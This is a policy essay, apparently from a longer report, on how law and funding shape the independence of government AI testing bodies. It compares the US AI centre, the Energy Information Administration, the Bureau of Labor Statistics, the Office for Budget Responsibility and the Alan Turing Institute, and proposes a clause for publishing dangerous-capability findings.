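The news website The Information reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

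The Associated Press followed on 8 November with the story that ABC News carried. Two former government officials said that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two knew about the continuing discussions and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Both stories rely on unnamed sources, but The Information's were serving officials and the Associated Press's had left government, so they probably had different reasons to talk. Both stories indicate that control was moving towards the White House, but it is unclear from them how formal the move was.

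No named official confirmed or denied the arrangement in either story. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but sent a general statement saying that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on risks from a council of scientific advisers. An unnamed White House official came closest to an official reply, telling The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

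The centre has not formally moved, and its October and November guidance still describes it as part of NIST. An informal reporting line may be worse for outsiders than an open transfer, because no document sets it out and they do not know whom to hold responsible. Even before the autumn, members of Congress had apparently reached different conclusions about who was responsible. Budd addressed the June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and copied Lutnick, while Khanna wrote to Lutnick.

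Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The hopeful reading has some merit, because distance had not given the centre much influence. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and someone briefed Fall on its abilities, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome. White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision among themselves. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's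 models to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Testers who reported to Kratsios and Cairncross might at least have been present for the discussions.

Even so, the centre could gain influence as an adviser while losing freedom to publish. If The Information's dates are right, Kratsios and Cairncross were already helping to manage the centre when officials paused its reports in June. If so, the centre published less during the first half-year of their involvement and, as far as anyone has reported, received no extra money. The executive order might have led to the pause anyway, and there is no public evidence that an official has changed a finding.

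NIST probably protected the centre's routine technical work. NIST has always produced guidance with a draft, a comment period and a publication number, and the centre's guidance of this kind continued after the pause. There is no sign that NIST protected the directors, the model reports or the reporting line. People higher up made the decisions about these, and they could bypass NIST or give it orders. An agency in the middle can stop an order from above only if its head is willing to refuse, which is risky for someone the president can dismiss.

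### The bill to put the centre into law

Congress may give the centre a firmer legal basis. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

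The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to vote each year to provide the money. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, a House rule kept the bill from going above $20 million. Obernolte also proposed removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew that too because nobody yet knew the right number.

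The table sets the bill, as Roll Call and Transformer describe it, against the seven powers.

| Power | What the bill would change |
|---|---|
| Existence | The administration could not lawfully abolish the centre without Congress |
| Remit | The centre's present tasks would have a basis in law |
| Money | Up to $20 million a year, if Congress votes for it |
| Staff and contracts | A limited number of specialist experts, still inside the Commerce Department |
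| Leaders | No fixed term or protection from dismissal reported |
| Publication | No right to publish without permission reported |
| Access to information | No power to demand models from companies reported |

Transformer argues that such a law would help insulate the centre from political influence and stop a hostile administration from abolishing it. The claim about abolition is more convincing, but nobody tried to abolish the centre in 2026. Even if the bill had been law that January, officials could probably still have removed Burns, paused the reports and asked the staff to report to the White House.

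An act of Congress would give the centre only limited protection from abolition. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the foreign aid agency, although Congress had established it in law. But an act would still give members of Congress a text to cite when they ask why the centre is not doing its job, and it might persuade good researchers that the centre will still exist in five years.

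The bill would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. Some members of Congress have considered the departments of Energy, War or State instead, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. A longer draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would take the centre out of NIST and have it license AI companies' auditors. Most Democrats disliked the draft because it would override many state laws on AI.

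Leaving NIST would remove one layer of officials between the centre and the secretary. The centre would also lose the protection of the agency's reputation, which once saved Astin's job. The president appoints the head of every department on the list, so none of these moves would free the centre from presidential control.

Neither Roll Call nor Transformer reports any step after the committee's vote. At that point, the bill still needed approval from the full House, the Senate and the President. If it does not pass both houses before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

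## Independence written into law for bodies inside government

The American AI centre has no legal right to publish without permission, but the Energy Information Administration (EIA), an office in the Energy Department, has had one since 1977. The EIA publishes the US government's energy figures and forecasts, and its head can publish a forecast that embarrasses the energy secretary without the secretary's approval. This freedom comes from a statutory independence clause, a provision in an act that bars ministers or officials from controlling specified decisions of a body. In principle, such a clause protects findings well, but it is less use to the person who publishes them if a president can dismiss that person immediately.

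### The Energy Information Administration's clause

Congress created the EIA in the act that set up the Energy Department, and the current text is in the U.S. Code, under *Energy Information Administration*. An Administrator runs the office, and the independence clause is a single sentence that gives the Administrator two freedoms:

- Nobody else in the department has to approve the collection or analysis of any information.
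- No other officer or employee of the United States has to approve, before publication, the substance of "any statistical or forecasting technical reports" that the Administrator has lawfully prepared.

The law protects the freedom to publish from the whole government, including White House staff, but it protects the freedom to collect and analyse data only from the department. A separate law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, requires White House budget office approval for most federal surveys. An official outside the department who disliked a line of research might therefore have more success obstructing the survey than the report.

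The wording leaves other gaps. The clause protects the "substance" of a report but does not mention its timing, so an official could argue that delaying a report by a month does not change its substance. It covers only technical reports, so a secretary could try to reclassify an unwelcome one as policy advice. And although nobody can require the Administrator to seek approval, a cautious Administrator could still send drafts to superiors and accept their suggestions, probably without outsiders ever learning of it.

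The clause has a forerunner in a 1976 law on the EIA's predecessor, the Office of Energy Information and Analysis. That law paired the director's freedom with duties to publish documentation for every statistical and forecast report, audit the office's methods periodically and publish the results. This was sensible because it let outsiders check work that officials could no longer check for them. Congress also required an annual professional audit of the EIA's performance. It repealed the section describing the audit in 1995, but the requirement is still in the EIA's law and still refers to that section.

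The EIA has better access to information than any AI testing body. It must require each major energy company to file a financial report at least once a year. It can also see energy information that other federal agencies hold, with two exceptions in *15 U.S.C. § 790g*. The first covers information that a law expressly forbids the other agency to share. The second applies whenever that agency decides that sharing would significantly impair its work, which lets it refuse almost at will.

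The law also protects part of the agency's remit, because Congress required particular publications by name. A secretary who disliked the figures on renewable electricity could not lawfully cancel the annual survey that produces them. Congress can still loosen these requirements, and in 2014 it allowed the survey of manufacturers' energy use to appear every four years instead of every two.

The law leaves a good deal exposed:

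- **Leaders.** The president appoints the Administrator with the Senate's consent. The Administrator must have suitable professional experience but has no fixed term and no protection from dismissal.
- **Money.** The law guarantees no particular sum, so the EIA depends on what the president requests and Congress votes.
- **Staff and contracts.** The EIA has no legal personality, and its staff work for the department.
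- **Extra work.** Under a provision of 1978, the secretary may use the EIA's "capabilities" for the department's energy research programmes as the secretary sees fit. Enough of this would leave little time for forecasts.
- **Rivals.** The secretary must delegate data-gathering powers to the Administrator but may do so on a "nonexclusive" basis, and so could ask another office for friendlier figures.

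It is hard to see who would enforce the clause in court, since the obvious plaintiff, the Administrator, serves at the president's pleasure and would be suing colleagues. The clause probably has most of its effect earlier, in private conversations. An official who wants a paragraph changed has no authority to insist, and an Administrator who refuses can cite an act of Congress instead of personal judgement. This protects the public only if the president has chosen an Administrator who is already inclined to refuse.

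### The commissioner who had a fixed term

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department, publishes America's monthly figures on jobs and prices. The president appoints its commissioner with the Senate's consent for "four years, unless sooner removed", under a law that goes back to the 1880s (*Commissioner; appointment and tenure of office; compensation* in the U.S. Code). The neighbouring sections authorise the commissioner to publish a bulletin on labour conditions, but they contain nothing like the EIA's clause.

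The law did little to protect the BLS's independence, but for a long time custom made up for this. According to the BLS, its first six commissioners served an average of 13.3 years, although each had to be reappointed every four years, and the first, Carroll Wright, served under five presidents.

On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported weak job growth for July and sharply cut its estimates for May and June. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, Trump wrote that the numbers were "rigged in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad". He offered no evidence for the accusation, according to the Reuters report *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026). The institute, a think tank that campaigns for workers, called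 the idea that a commissioner personally produces the figures "preposterous". McEntarfer was about nineteen months into her term, and 86 senators had voted to confirm her, including JD Vance, now the vice president.

The term did not make the dismissal unlawful. By itself, a fixed term "might inhibit, but not prevent" removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. A fixed term sets a normal date of departure, so a new president inherits the head of the agency instead of replacing everyone at once, and an early dismissal is easy to recognize. It also lets the president quietly drop the head when the term ends. The head has a right to stay until then only if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal. American laws usually limit them to "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in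 office", which lawyers call "for-cause" protection.

The requirement for Senate consent mattered more than the commissioner's term. Senators could not keep McEntarfer in the job, but some of them evidently influenced who replaced her. Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. A long-serving deputy ran the bureau for a year. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined the BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The vote was 51 to 47, but it covered dozens of nominees, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of Matsumoto. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, told Mutikani that Matsumoto resembled earlier commissioners and was much less worrying than Antoni.

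More encouragingly, Mutikani found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the bureau's figures. McEntarfer's dismissal also failed to produce better numbers, if that was Trump's aim. The bureau reported job losses in some months of both 2025 and 2026, and hours before the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, it published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to the dismissal.

The BLS's working methods probably explain this better than its law does. The commissioner is its only political appointee, and career staff compile the figures by a published method on a fixed timetable. Changing a number would take the cooperation of many people, any of whom could disclose it. An AI testing body lacks most of these safeguards. It publishes few reports, at irregular intervals, only a handful of people understand each one, and outsiders don't know when a report on a particular model is due.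 It therefore needs more legal protection than the BLS does.

Lack of money did more visible harm to the statistics than the dismissal did. The bureau lost many experienced staff to layoffs and resignations in 2025, and at the start of 2026 more than a third of its senior posts were estimated to be vacant. It shrank the sample for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown prevented it from publishing an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first time it had missed a month. No one had to alter a finding to cause this damage, and governments of both parties have underfunded the bureau.

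The administration wants to move about 50,000 federal employees, mostly career staff who work on policy, into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, which would make them easier to dismiss. Groshen fears that officials will apply it to statisticians by arguing that the numbers they produce affect policy. The same argument would apply to almost anyone who tests AI models for a government.

### Removal protection after Trump v. Slaughter

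A natural remedy would be to protect the head of such a bureau from dismissal without cause, but the Supreme Court has made that much harder. Since 1935 Congress had relied on the Court's decision in *Humphrey's Executor* to protect the members of commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for cause, so Slaughter sued.

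The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president. Officials therefore use that power on the president's behalf, and a president cannot answer for officials the president cannot legally dismiss. The Court regards the FTC's work of making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive. It struck down the commissioners' protection from dismissal and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

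The ruling would not have changed McEntarfer's case, because the BLS law never limited the grounds for dismissal. Congress can still set fixed terms, but it mostly cannot stop the president from dismissing officials early, at least those with executive power. In a footnote, Roberts cites James Madison's 1789 proposal that the Comptroller of the Treasury should serve a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President", which is almost identical to the wording of the BLS law.

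Congress's power to protect the head of a body that only does research is less certain. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to define the outer limits of executive power. It recalled an earlier case that had treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate, as a separate category. An office that tests models and reports its findings could fairly claim to use only such powers. But the Court had in mind bodies that assist Congress, and added that Congress "may not foist those agencies upon the President". A centre in the Commerce Department that briefs the White House and negotiates with companies for the administration would be hard to fit within that description, so a protected director there would probably lose in court.

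The claim would weaken further if Congress gave the centre power to demand models from developers. Under the ruling, an agency that enforces a law against private parties exercises executive power. American legislators may therefore have to choose between giving testers the power to compel companies to cooperate and protecting them from being dismissed at will by the president.

Two possible exceptions are of limited help. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a body founded in 2023 can hardly claim. The other exception is for "inferior officers", who work under a presidential appointee. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court has twice let Congress restrict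 the removal of some inferior officers. It adds that the Court did not decide in Slaughter's case whether Congress still may. The director of the AI centre, who reports to the head of NIST, might count as an inferior officer. The three dissenting judges predicted "chaos" over questions like these.

The majority argues that voters should know whom to blame when officials use power badly. This argument is strong for an agency that fines companies but much weaker for one that measures things, because measurements of unemployment, or of a model's ability to write malicious software, should not depend on who is president. Voters are also less able to judge a president who can dismiss the people doing the measuring.

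A publication clause now looks like the safer tool in the United States, because it doesn't restrict dismissal. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. The EIA's clause applies to one agency, so it is not quite a general rule, and a president could challenge it as interference with the control of subordinates. But as things stand, the head of the EIA can publish a report first, and the president can only dismiss the head once it is public.

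### The Office for Budget Responsibility

Parliament faces no such constitutional obstacle and can restrict a minister's power of dismissal by passing an act. It did so for the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the economic and fiscal forecasts behind each British Budget. Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the OBR is a body corporate with its own legal personality. According to the act's official notes, it still acts on behalf of the Crown and its employees are civil servants.

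The OBR's main duty is to examine and report on whether the public finances are sustainable, and it must produce forecasts at least twice a year. It has "complete discretion" in doing this, subject to a few limits, and must work objectively, transparently and impartially. The Treasury may give it guidance, for example on when to publish a forecast, in a document called the Charter for Budget Responsibility. The Charter may not prescribe the OBR's methods, so ministers cannot choose the economic model behind its forecasts. The Treasury must publish a draft of any new guidance at least 28 days before it goes to Parliament, and the House of Commons must approve the final version.

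The OBR also has to publish every report it makes under its main duty and lay it before Parliament. The EIA's head can publish without approval but has no such duty. A duty protects readers better when the head is timid, because withholding a finished report would break the law.

In return, the OBR must take the government's policies as given and may not consider what any alternative would do. It can report that a tax cut will add to the debt, but not that a smaller one would have been wiser. This narrow remit keeps it out of most party arguments, which probably makes its independence easier for ministers to tolerate. It also means the public doesn't get some of the most useful analysis the OBR could do.

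The act gives the OBR a right of access to all government information that it reasonably needs, and lets it require officials to explain that information. Any law that restricts disclosure overrides this right. This limit has little effect on access to tax receipts, but it would matter a great deal to a body that worked with secret information.

For the OBR's first thirteen years, a government could announce major measures without asking it for a forecast. Liz Truss's government did this in September 2022, when it announced large tax cuts. Parliament responded in 2024 by adding a section to the law. If ministers plan a large enough measure, the Treasury must now ask the OBR for a forecast first. If it doesn't, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee (the MPs who oversee the Treasury) and publish its own costing. Temporary measures in an emergency are exempt. The provision would be worth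 copying for AI. A testing body could be required to tell a committee when ministers adopt a powerful model that nobody has asked it to test.

Parliament can loosen these rules as easily as it tightened them. The Finance Act 2026 reduced how often the OBR must judge whether the government is meeting its main fiscal target, from at least twice a year to at least once. There may be good reasons for this, since two assessments a year encourage constant small tax changes. Even so, a government with a majority used a long tax bill to change its own watchdog's duties.

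### A veto over appointments and dismissals

The Chancellor of the Exchequer, who heads the Treasury, appoints the OBR's chair and two other expert members, but only with the Treasury Committee's consent. Each serves a five-year term and can serve one more. The Chancellor can dismiss them on listed grounds, such as misconduct, bankruptcy or long absence, again with the committee's consent. The non-executive members must report every year on whether the OBR has had complete discretion and commission an outside review of its work at least every five years.

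The committee's veto is slightly less independent than it looks, because seven of its eleven members in September 2026 belonged to the governing party. Hanretty and Koop raised this problem about appointments by parliaments. But the committee's backbenchers have their own reputations to protect and they question candidates in public, so a Chancellor who wanted to appoint a friend would at least have to choose one who could withstand that questioning.

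The Treasury funds the Office for Budget Responsibility through a grant, to which it may attach conditions, and sets its members' pay. The Chancellor decides the members' terms of appointment, and breaching those terms is one of the grounds for dismissal.

Parliament went further in another part of the same act, for the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the government's spending. The auditor serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses can dismiss them. The audit office submits its budget to a commission of MPs, which must consider the Treasury's advice but need not follow it. A statute can therefore protect a body's leaders and budget if legislators want it to. But the auditor is an officer of the House of Commons and not legally a servant of the Crown, so this protection came with leaving the government altogether. An AI testing body that left the government would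 have to negotiate for the secret material it now gets as part of it.

The veto's limits became visible in late 2025. On 15 July the committee had approved a second term for the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, and said it was satisfied with his "personal independence" (OBR, *Richard Hughes reappointment confirmed by Commons Treasury Committee*, 2025). On 26 November outsiders opened the OBR's Budget report before the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had announced the Budget. In *Letter from Richard Hughes to Dame Meg Hillier MP* (2025), Hughes promised the committee's chair an investigation that would report to both the Treasury and the committee. The investigators called the leak the "worst failure" in the OBR's fifteen years, according to Scotson's *OBR chair resigns over Budget leak* (2025), and Hughes resigned on 1 December.

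Hughes resigned over an early release rather than being dismissed over a forecast. RNZ's *Head of UK budget watchdog quits after early release* (2025) reports that the investigation blamed weak IT and failures of leadership, and many chief executives would have gone after a mistake of that size. But City AM's *OBR chair Richard Hughes resigns after leak ‘inflicted heavy damage’ on watchdog* reports that he had "faced pressure from the government since the leak", and the OBR already had critics in politics. The Chancellor needs the committee's consent to dismiss a chair, but a chair can resign simply by writing to the Chancellor, so the act can't stop a minister from making the job unpleasant. Hughes wrote that leaving would help the OBR to recover, and a conscientious head may well resign for the body's sake even when the law would have let them fight to stay.

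McEntarfer lost the job within hours, over a report in which nobody had shown an error, whereas Hughes left after the OBR itself had set up an investigation into a lapse that nobody disputed. Reeves took almost seven months to nominate a successor, Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College, and the committee had "the final say", according to Civil Service World's *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair* (2026).

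The veto also gave the Treasury Committee a stake in the OBR's survival. The committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) describes how it opened an inquiry within two weeks of the resignation and took evidence from former chairs and foreign experts. In September 2026 the committee concluded that politicians should stop blaming the OBR for hard choices, and it rejected calls for fundamental reform of the OBR's position or independence. It announced these conclusions in a press notice, *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026). Nobody in Parliament did as much for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and no committee had a formal role in choosing its leaders.

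### Which powers a clause can secure

The American and British laws suggest that a statute works well for some of the seven powers and hardly at all for others.

| Power | EIA | OBR | What a clause can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | No approval needed for the substance of technical reports | A duty to publish | Secure it almost completely, except for secret material |
| Remit | Congress names surveys, but the secretary can add work | Ministers may guide timing but not methods | Secure the methods and core subjects, but not staff time |
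| Access to information | Company reports and most federal energy data | Government information only | Secure it, unless another law forbids disclosure |
| Existence | Only Congress can abolish it | Only Parliament can abolish it | Secure it against ministers, but not against a majority in the legislature |
| Leaders | The president can dismiss the head at will | A committee must agree to appointments and dismissals | Secure it in Britain, but now only in part in the United States |
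| Staff and contracts | The department's | Its own, though its employees are civil servants | Secure it by giving the body legal personality |
| Money | Whatever Congress votes | A Treasury grant with conditions | Require a fair process, but rarely a fair amount |

Publication comes first because a ban on interference is easy to write and a breach is easy to recognise. Money comes last because legislatures don't like to commit funds years ahead, though a right to publish is of little use to a body that can't afford to do the work. The seesaw effect that Ioannidou and colleagues found in central banks suggests that pressure will shift to money and appointments once a clause blocks other forms of interference. The recent history of the BLS fits this pattern, although the BLS had no such clause.

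### A clause for findings about dangerous abilities

Neither law would fit an AI testing body as it stands, because energy prices and tax receipts are seldom dangerous to publish, while a report on how much a model helps someone make a nerve agent might be. The EIA's law excuses it from releasing anything that falls under the exemptions in America's Freedom of Information Act, which include properly classified documents and trade secrets. If Congress copied that clause unchanged for an AI body, an official could keep a report from the public by classifying it, without altering its contents.

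A better clause would have to settle who decides that a finding is too dangerous to publish, by what test and how quickly. The rule on the EIA's access to other agencies' data is a warning here, because it lets the agency with something to hide judge its own case. A British version might run roughly like this:

1. The director needs nobody's approval for the methods, results or conclusions of an evaluation, and must publish each one within a fixed period.
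2. A security reviewer, who does not work for the minister responsible for AI policy, may within 30 days remove details that would materially help someone cause serious harm.
3. The reviewer may delete but not rewrite, must give the director written reasons, and may not consider embarrassment to the government or to a company.
4. If the reviewer does nothing in that time, the director publishes.
5. The full text goes to a parliamentary committee that can read secret documents, along with the reviewer's reasons.

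The last rule is modelled on the OBR's duty to alert the Treasury Committee. In Britain the alert would naturally go to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members already see classified material. The committee could not publish the finding either, but it would know if the reviewer kept deleting results about systems the government had bought.

A criminal can learn which model to try even from a gap in a report, for example if the testers publish results on cyberattacks for ten models and leave the eleventh blank. The clause could let the reviewer withhold an entire report in rare cases, provided that the body publishes a yearly count of withheld reports. That would give a minister more room for abuse, though less than an unwritten and unlimited security review does. Thirty days may also be too long when developers release new models every few months, and too short if the developer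 needs time to fix a fault the testers found.

The definition of an evaluation would matter as much as the security rules. The OBR's arrangement is a useful guide, since it strongly protects measurement and forecasts but does not protect recommendations. A similar clause would protect the finding "This model helped novices complete the task twice as often", but not the recommendation "the government should delay its release". Under such a clause, the AI Security Institute's directors could have published the predictions in their November letter without Burnham's agreement, but they would have needed permission to add advice on how to respond.

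A clause of this kind cannot bind a company that shares its model voluntarily. The developer can make secrecy a condition of access, or withdraw from testing after a bad report. The director would still have the right to publish findings, but staff could no longer examine the model. A legal power to demand access would solve this, though in the United States it would further weaken any case for protecting the director from dismissal.

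## Separate legal bodies that depend on government money: the Alan Turing Institute and ARIA

Giving a research body its own legal personality is an obvious remedy for the weakness of a directorate. The AI Security Institute has none, so a minister could change its research subjects by instruction. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a charity with its own trustees, and no minister can give it orders. But the government is its main funder, so it agreed to do more defence work about six weeks after the same minister asked for it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for high-risk research, has stronger protection in an act of Parliament. Its difficulty in 2026 was with an AI company, and its sponsor department had to help deal with the problem.

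### A charity with one main funder

Five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body, founded the Turing Institute in 2015, and eight more universities joined in 2018, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Jane Hillston appointed to the Turing's Board of Trustees*. The institute began with data science and added AI in 2017.

The institute is legally both a company and a charity. It employs its own staff and signs its own contracts, and its company directors are also its charity trustees. The Charity Commission's *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* lists nine trustees, who are legally responsible for controlling the charity's work. In May 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised for at least two more. The board itself may appoint them, for three years with the option of another term, and ministers have no formal part in choosing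 trustees. The role is unpaid and takes about twenty days a year. The founding universities have some say over the institute's rules, because the Alan Turing Institute (2024) needed their agreement to revise its governance.

The position of the Alan Turing Institute's trustees is close to that of the Nuffield Foundation's trustees, except that the Foundation is funded by an endowment. In 2024 the government promised the institute £100 million over five years, which EPSRC pays out, according to UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. To replace that £20 million a year, the institute would need a £500 million endowment paying out 4% a year, which is nearly as large as the Foundation's. The institute also has some philanthropic and private funders, but they could not easily replace the government's funding.

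### The Haldane principle

The institute's government money comes through a system meant to keep politicians from choosing research projects. This rule is called the Haldane principle, after Lord Haldane, whose committee reported on the machinery of government in 1918. It was only a convention until Parliament created UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that now contains EPSRC and the other research councils. The UK Parliament's *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* (2017) defines it as the view that decisions on individual proposals are "best taken following an evaluation" of the research's quality and likely impact, for instance by peer review. The British Academy (2017) welcomed the wording because people with the right expertise would make those decisions.

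The protection covers only individual proposals, so a minister can ask for more defence research and less health research provided that experts still pick the projects. Under the 2017 act, the secretary of state must have regard to the principle when making a grant or giving a direction to UKRI for the work of the research councils, but can still decide against it after considering it properly. The secretary of state must also have regard to UKRI's advice and to a reasonable balance between the councils and Research England, which funds universities. These protections do not apply when a minister writes to a charity.

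There is a good case for letting ministers set broad research priorities but not choose between individual proposals. Peer reviewers can judge which of two cancer studies is better, but they can't tell a country whether it needs cancer research more than protection from cyberattacks. Voters elect governments partly to settle such questions. This division is hard to maintain, however, when an institute has one main funder. If a minister changes the institute's mission, projects that reviewers approved will close even though no one judged them to be bad.

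### The letter of July 2025

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, in early July 2025. According to BBC News' *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*, Kyle wanted the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning AI that Britain can build or run without relying on other countries. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes him as writing that the institute's other work "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus". Villegas (2025), in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, reported that Kyle also asked for a leadership team that reflected the new priority.

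Kyle had instructed the AI Security Institute five months earlier, but he sent the Alan Turing Institute, a charity, a request tied to its funding. He wrote that it "should continue to receive the funding needed to implement reforms", but that further investment would depend on delivering the government's vision, and that a review of its longer-term funding could follow in 2026. Briefly's *Turing Institute Chief Scientist takes acting CEO role* describes this as a threat to funding and says that the guarantee covered only one year. Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the money, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*. The passages the BBC reported are milder, but trustees with salaries to pay would almost certainly have understood that funding depended on compliance.

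Ministers continued to call the institute independent. In a written answer of 10 July, Feryal Clark told MPs that it was "an independent organisation" and was handling the realignment internally (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). By September another minister, Patrick Vallance, was saying that the government was working closely with UKRI and the institute "to deliver on" the secretary of state's vision (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). The two answers are compatible because the trustees were free to decide, while the government was helping to make sure that they decided as Kyle wished.

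Jean Innes, the chief executive, and Gurr gave their formal reply on 15 August. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that they called it the institute's "duty" to help protect the country and agreed to "step up" defence work. Environment and health research would continue where it could support the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty* reported that a "significant" number of projects would close, finish or move elsewhere.

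The trustees could legally have refused Kyle's request, because he had no power to dismiss them and they had to act in the charity's interests, not the government's. But trustees must also look after their charity's finances. If they had lost its main income to protect a few research programmes, staff and donors could fairly have accused them of recklessness. Defence research presumably fits the purposes of a national data science institute, so accepting was safer for both the trustees and the institute's budget. Their duty to the charity would have given them stronger grounds to refuse if Kyle had asked for something outside those purposes, such as campaign material.

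### How much was Kyle's doing

The institute was in trouble before Kyle sent his letter. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported that a panel of outside experts had found that the institute's structure was holding it back, although the panel also saw clear value in its work. At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter saying they had no confidence in the institute's leaders. In April 2025 its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said it would take forward only 22 of its 104 projects. Kyle wrote three months later, so he cannot have caused most of the cuts.

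UnHerd (2025) argued more strongly against the institute, saying that it had done little for British AI and had failed to warn the government of major developments, and that the staff who complained to newspapers and regulators were largely people whose projects it had cut. If so, Kyle was doing what any funder should do with a disappointing grantee. That is a fair point about funding, but it doesn't explain why the institute should focus on defence. An institute that covers too many subjects could concentrate on health instead, or on advising the government about AI, which is what Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted it to do. He did not object to some defence work but thought the government was using the new focus as cover for institutional failure, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025).

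The same article reports that at a staff meeting in September, leaders said health and environment work might continue with money from other funders, then said the institute had to concentrate on the government's priorities. They allegedly added that digital society and policy did not interest ministers. Kyle is not known to have asked for an end to policy research. If the account is right, managers were guessing what ministers wanted and cutting work to match, which is the kind of loss of independence that Hanretty and Koop's definition is meant to cover. However, the account is second-hand and came out during a bitter dispute over jobs.

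A spokesperson for the department said the institute was independent but "heavily reliant on public funding", so it was fair for the government to have "some kind of input on its future".

### New leaders and a narrower mission

Innes announced on 4 September 2025 that she would step down. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reports that the Charity Commission had already opened a compliance case after staff complained about governance and culture. Outsiders cannot tell how much the minister, the staff and the restructuring each contributed to her resignation. Kyle lost the technology post in a reshuffle the same month, with no visible change in policy, so the policy was evidently the government's and not only his.

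In October the institute announced a programme that included a mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattack. It had also asked Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore, to advise its board on how to support the government's aims in defence and intelligence, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025). Girolami ran the institute until a permanent chief executive arrived.

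UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, published in April 2026, praises the institute's science but says its strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core", board seats for important stakeholders, and a value-for-money framework that EPSRC would have to agree. It also wanted the institute to reinstate outside scientific advice and scrutiny, so some of this had evidently lapsed during the upheaval.

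The panel was independent, and its members may have reached Kyle's conclusion on the merits. But they were judging whether the institute met national needs, and the government had spent the previous nine months saying what those needs were. UKRI then gave the institute until September to produce a plan for outsiders to assess. So the research funding system, which protects individual proposals from ministers under the Haldane principle, was helping to carry out a minister's choice of mission, though this was not improper.

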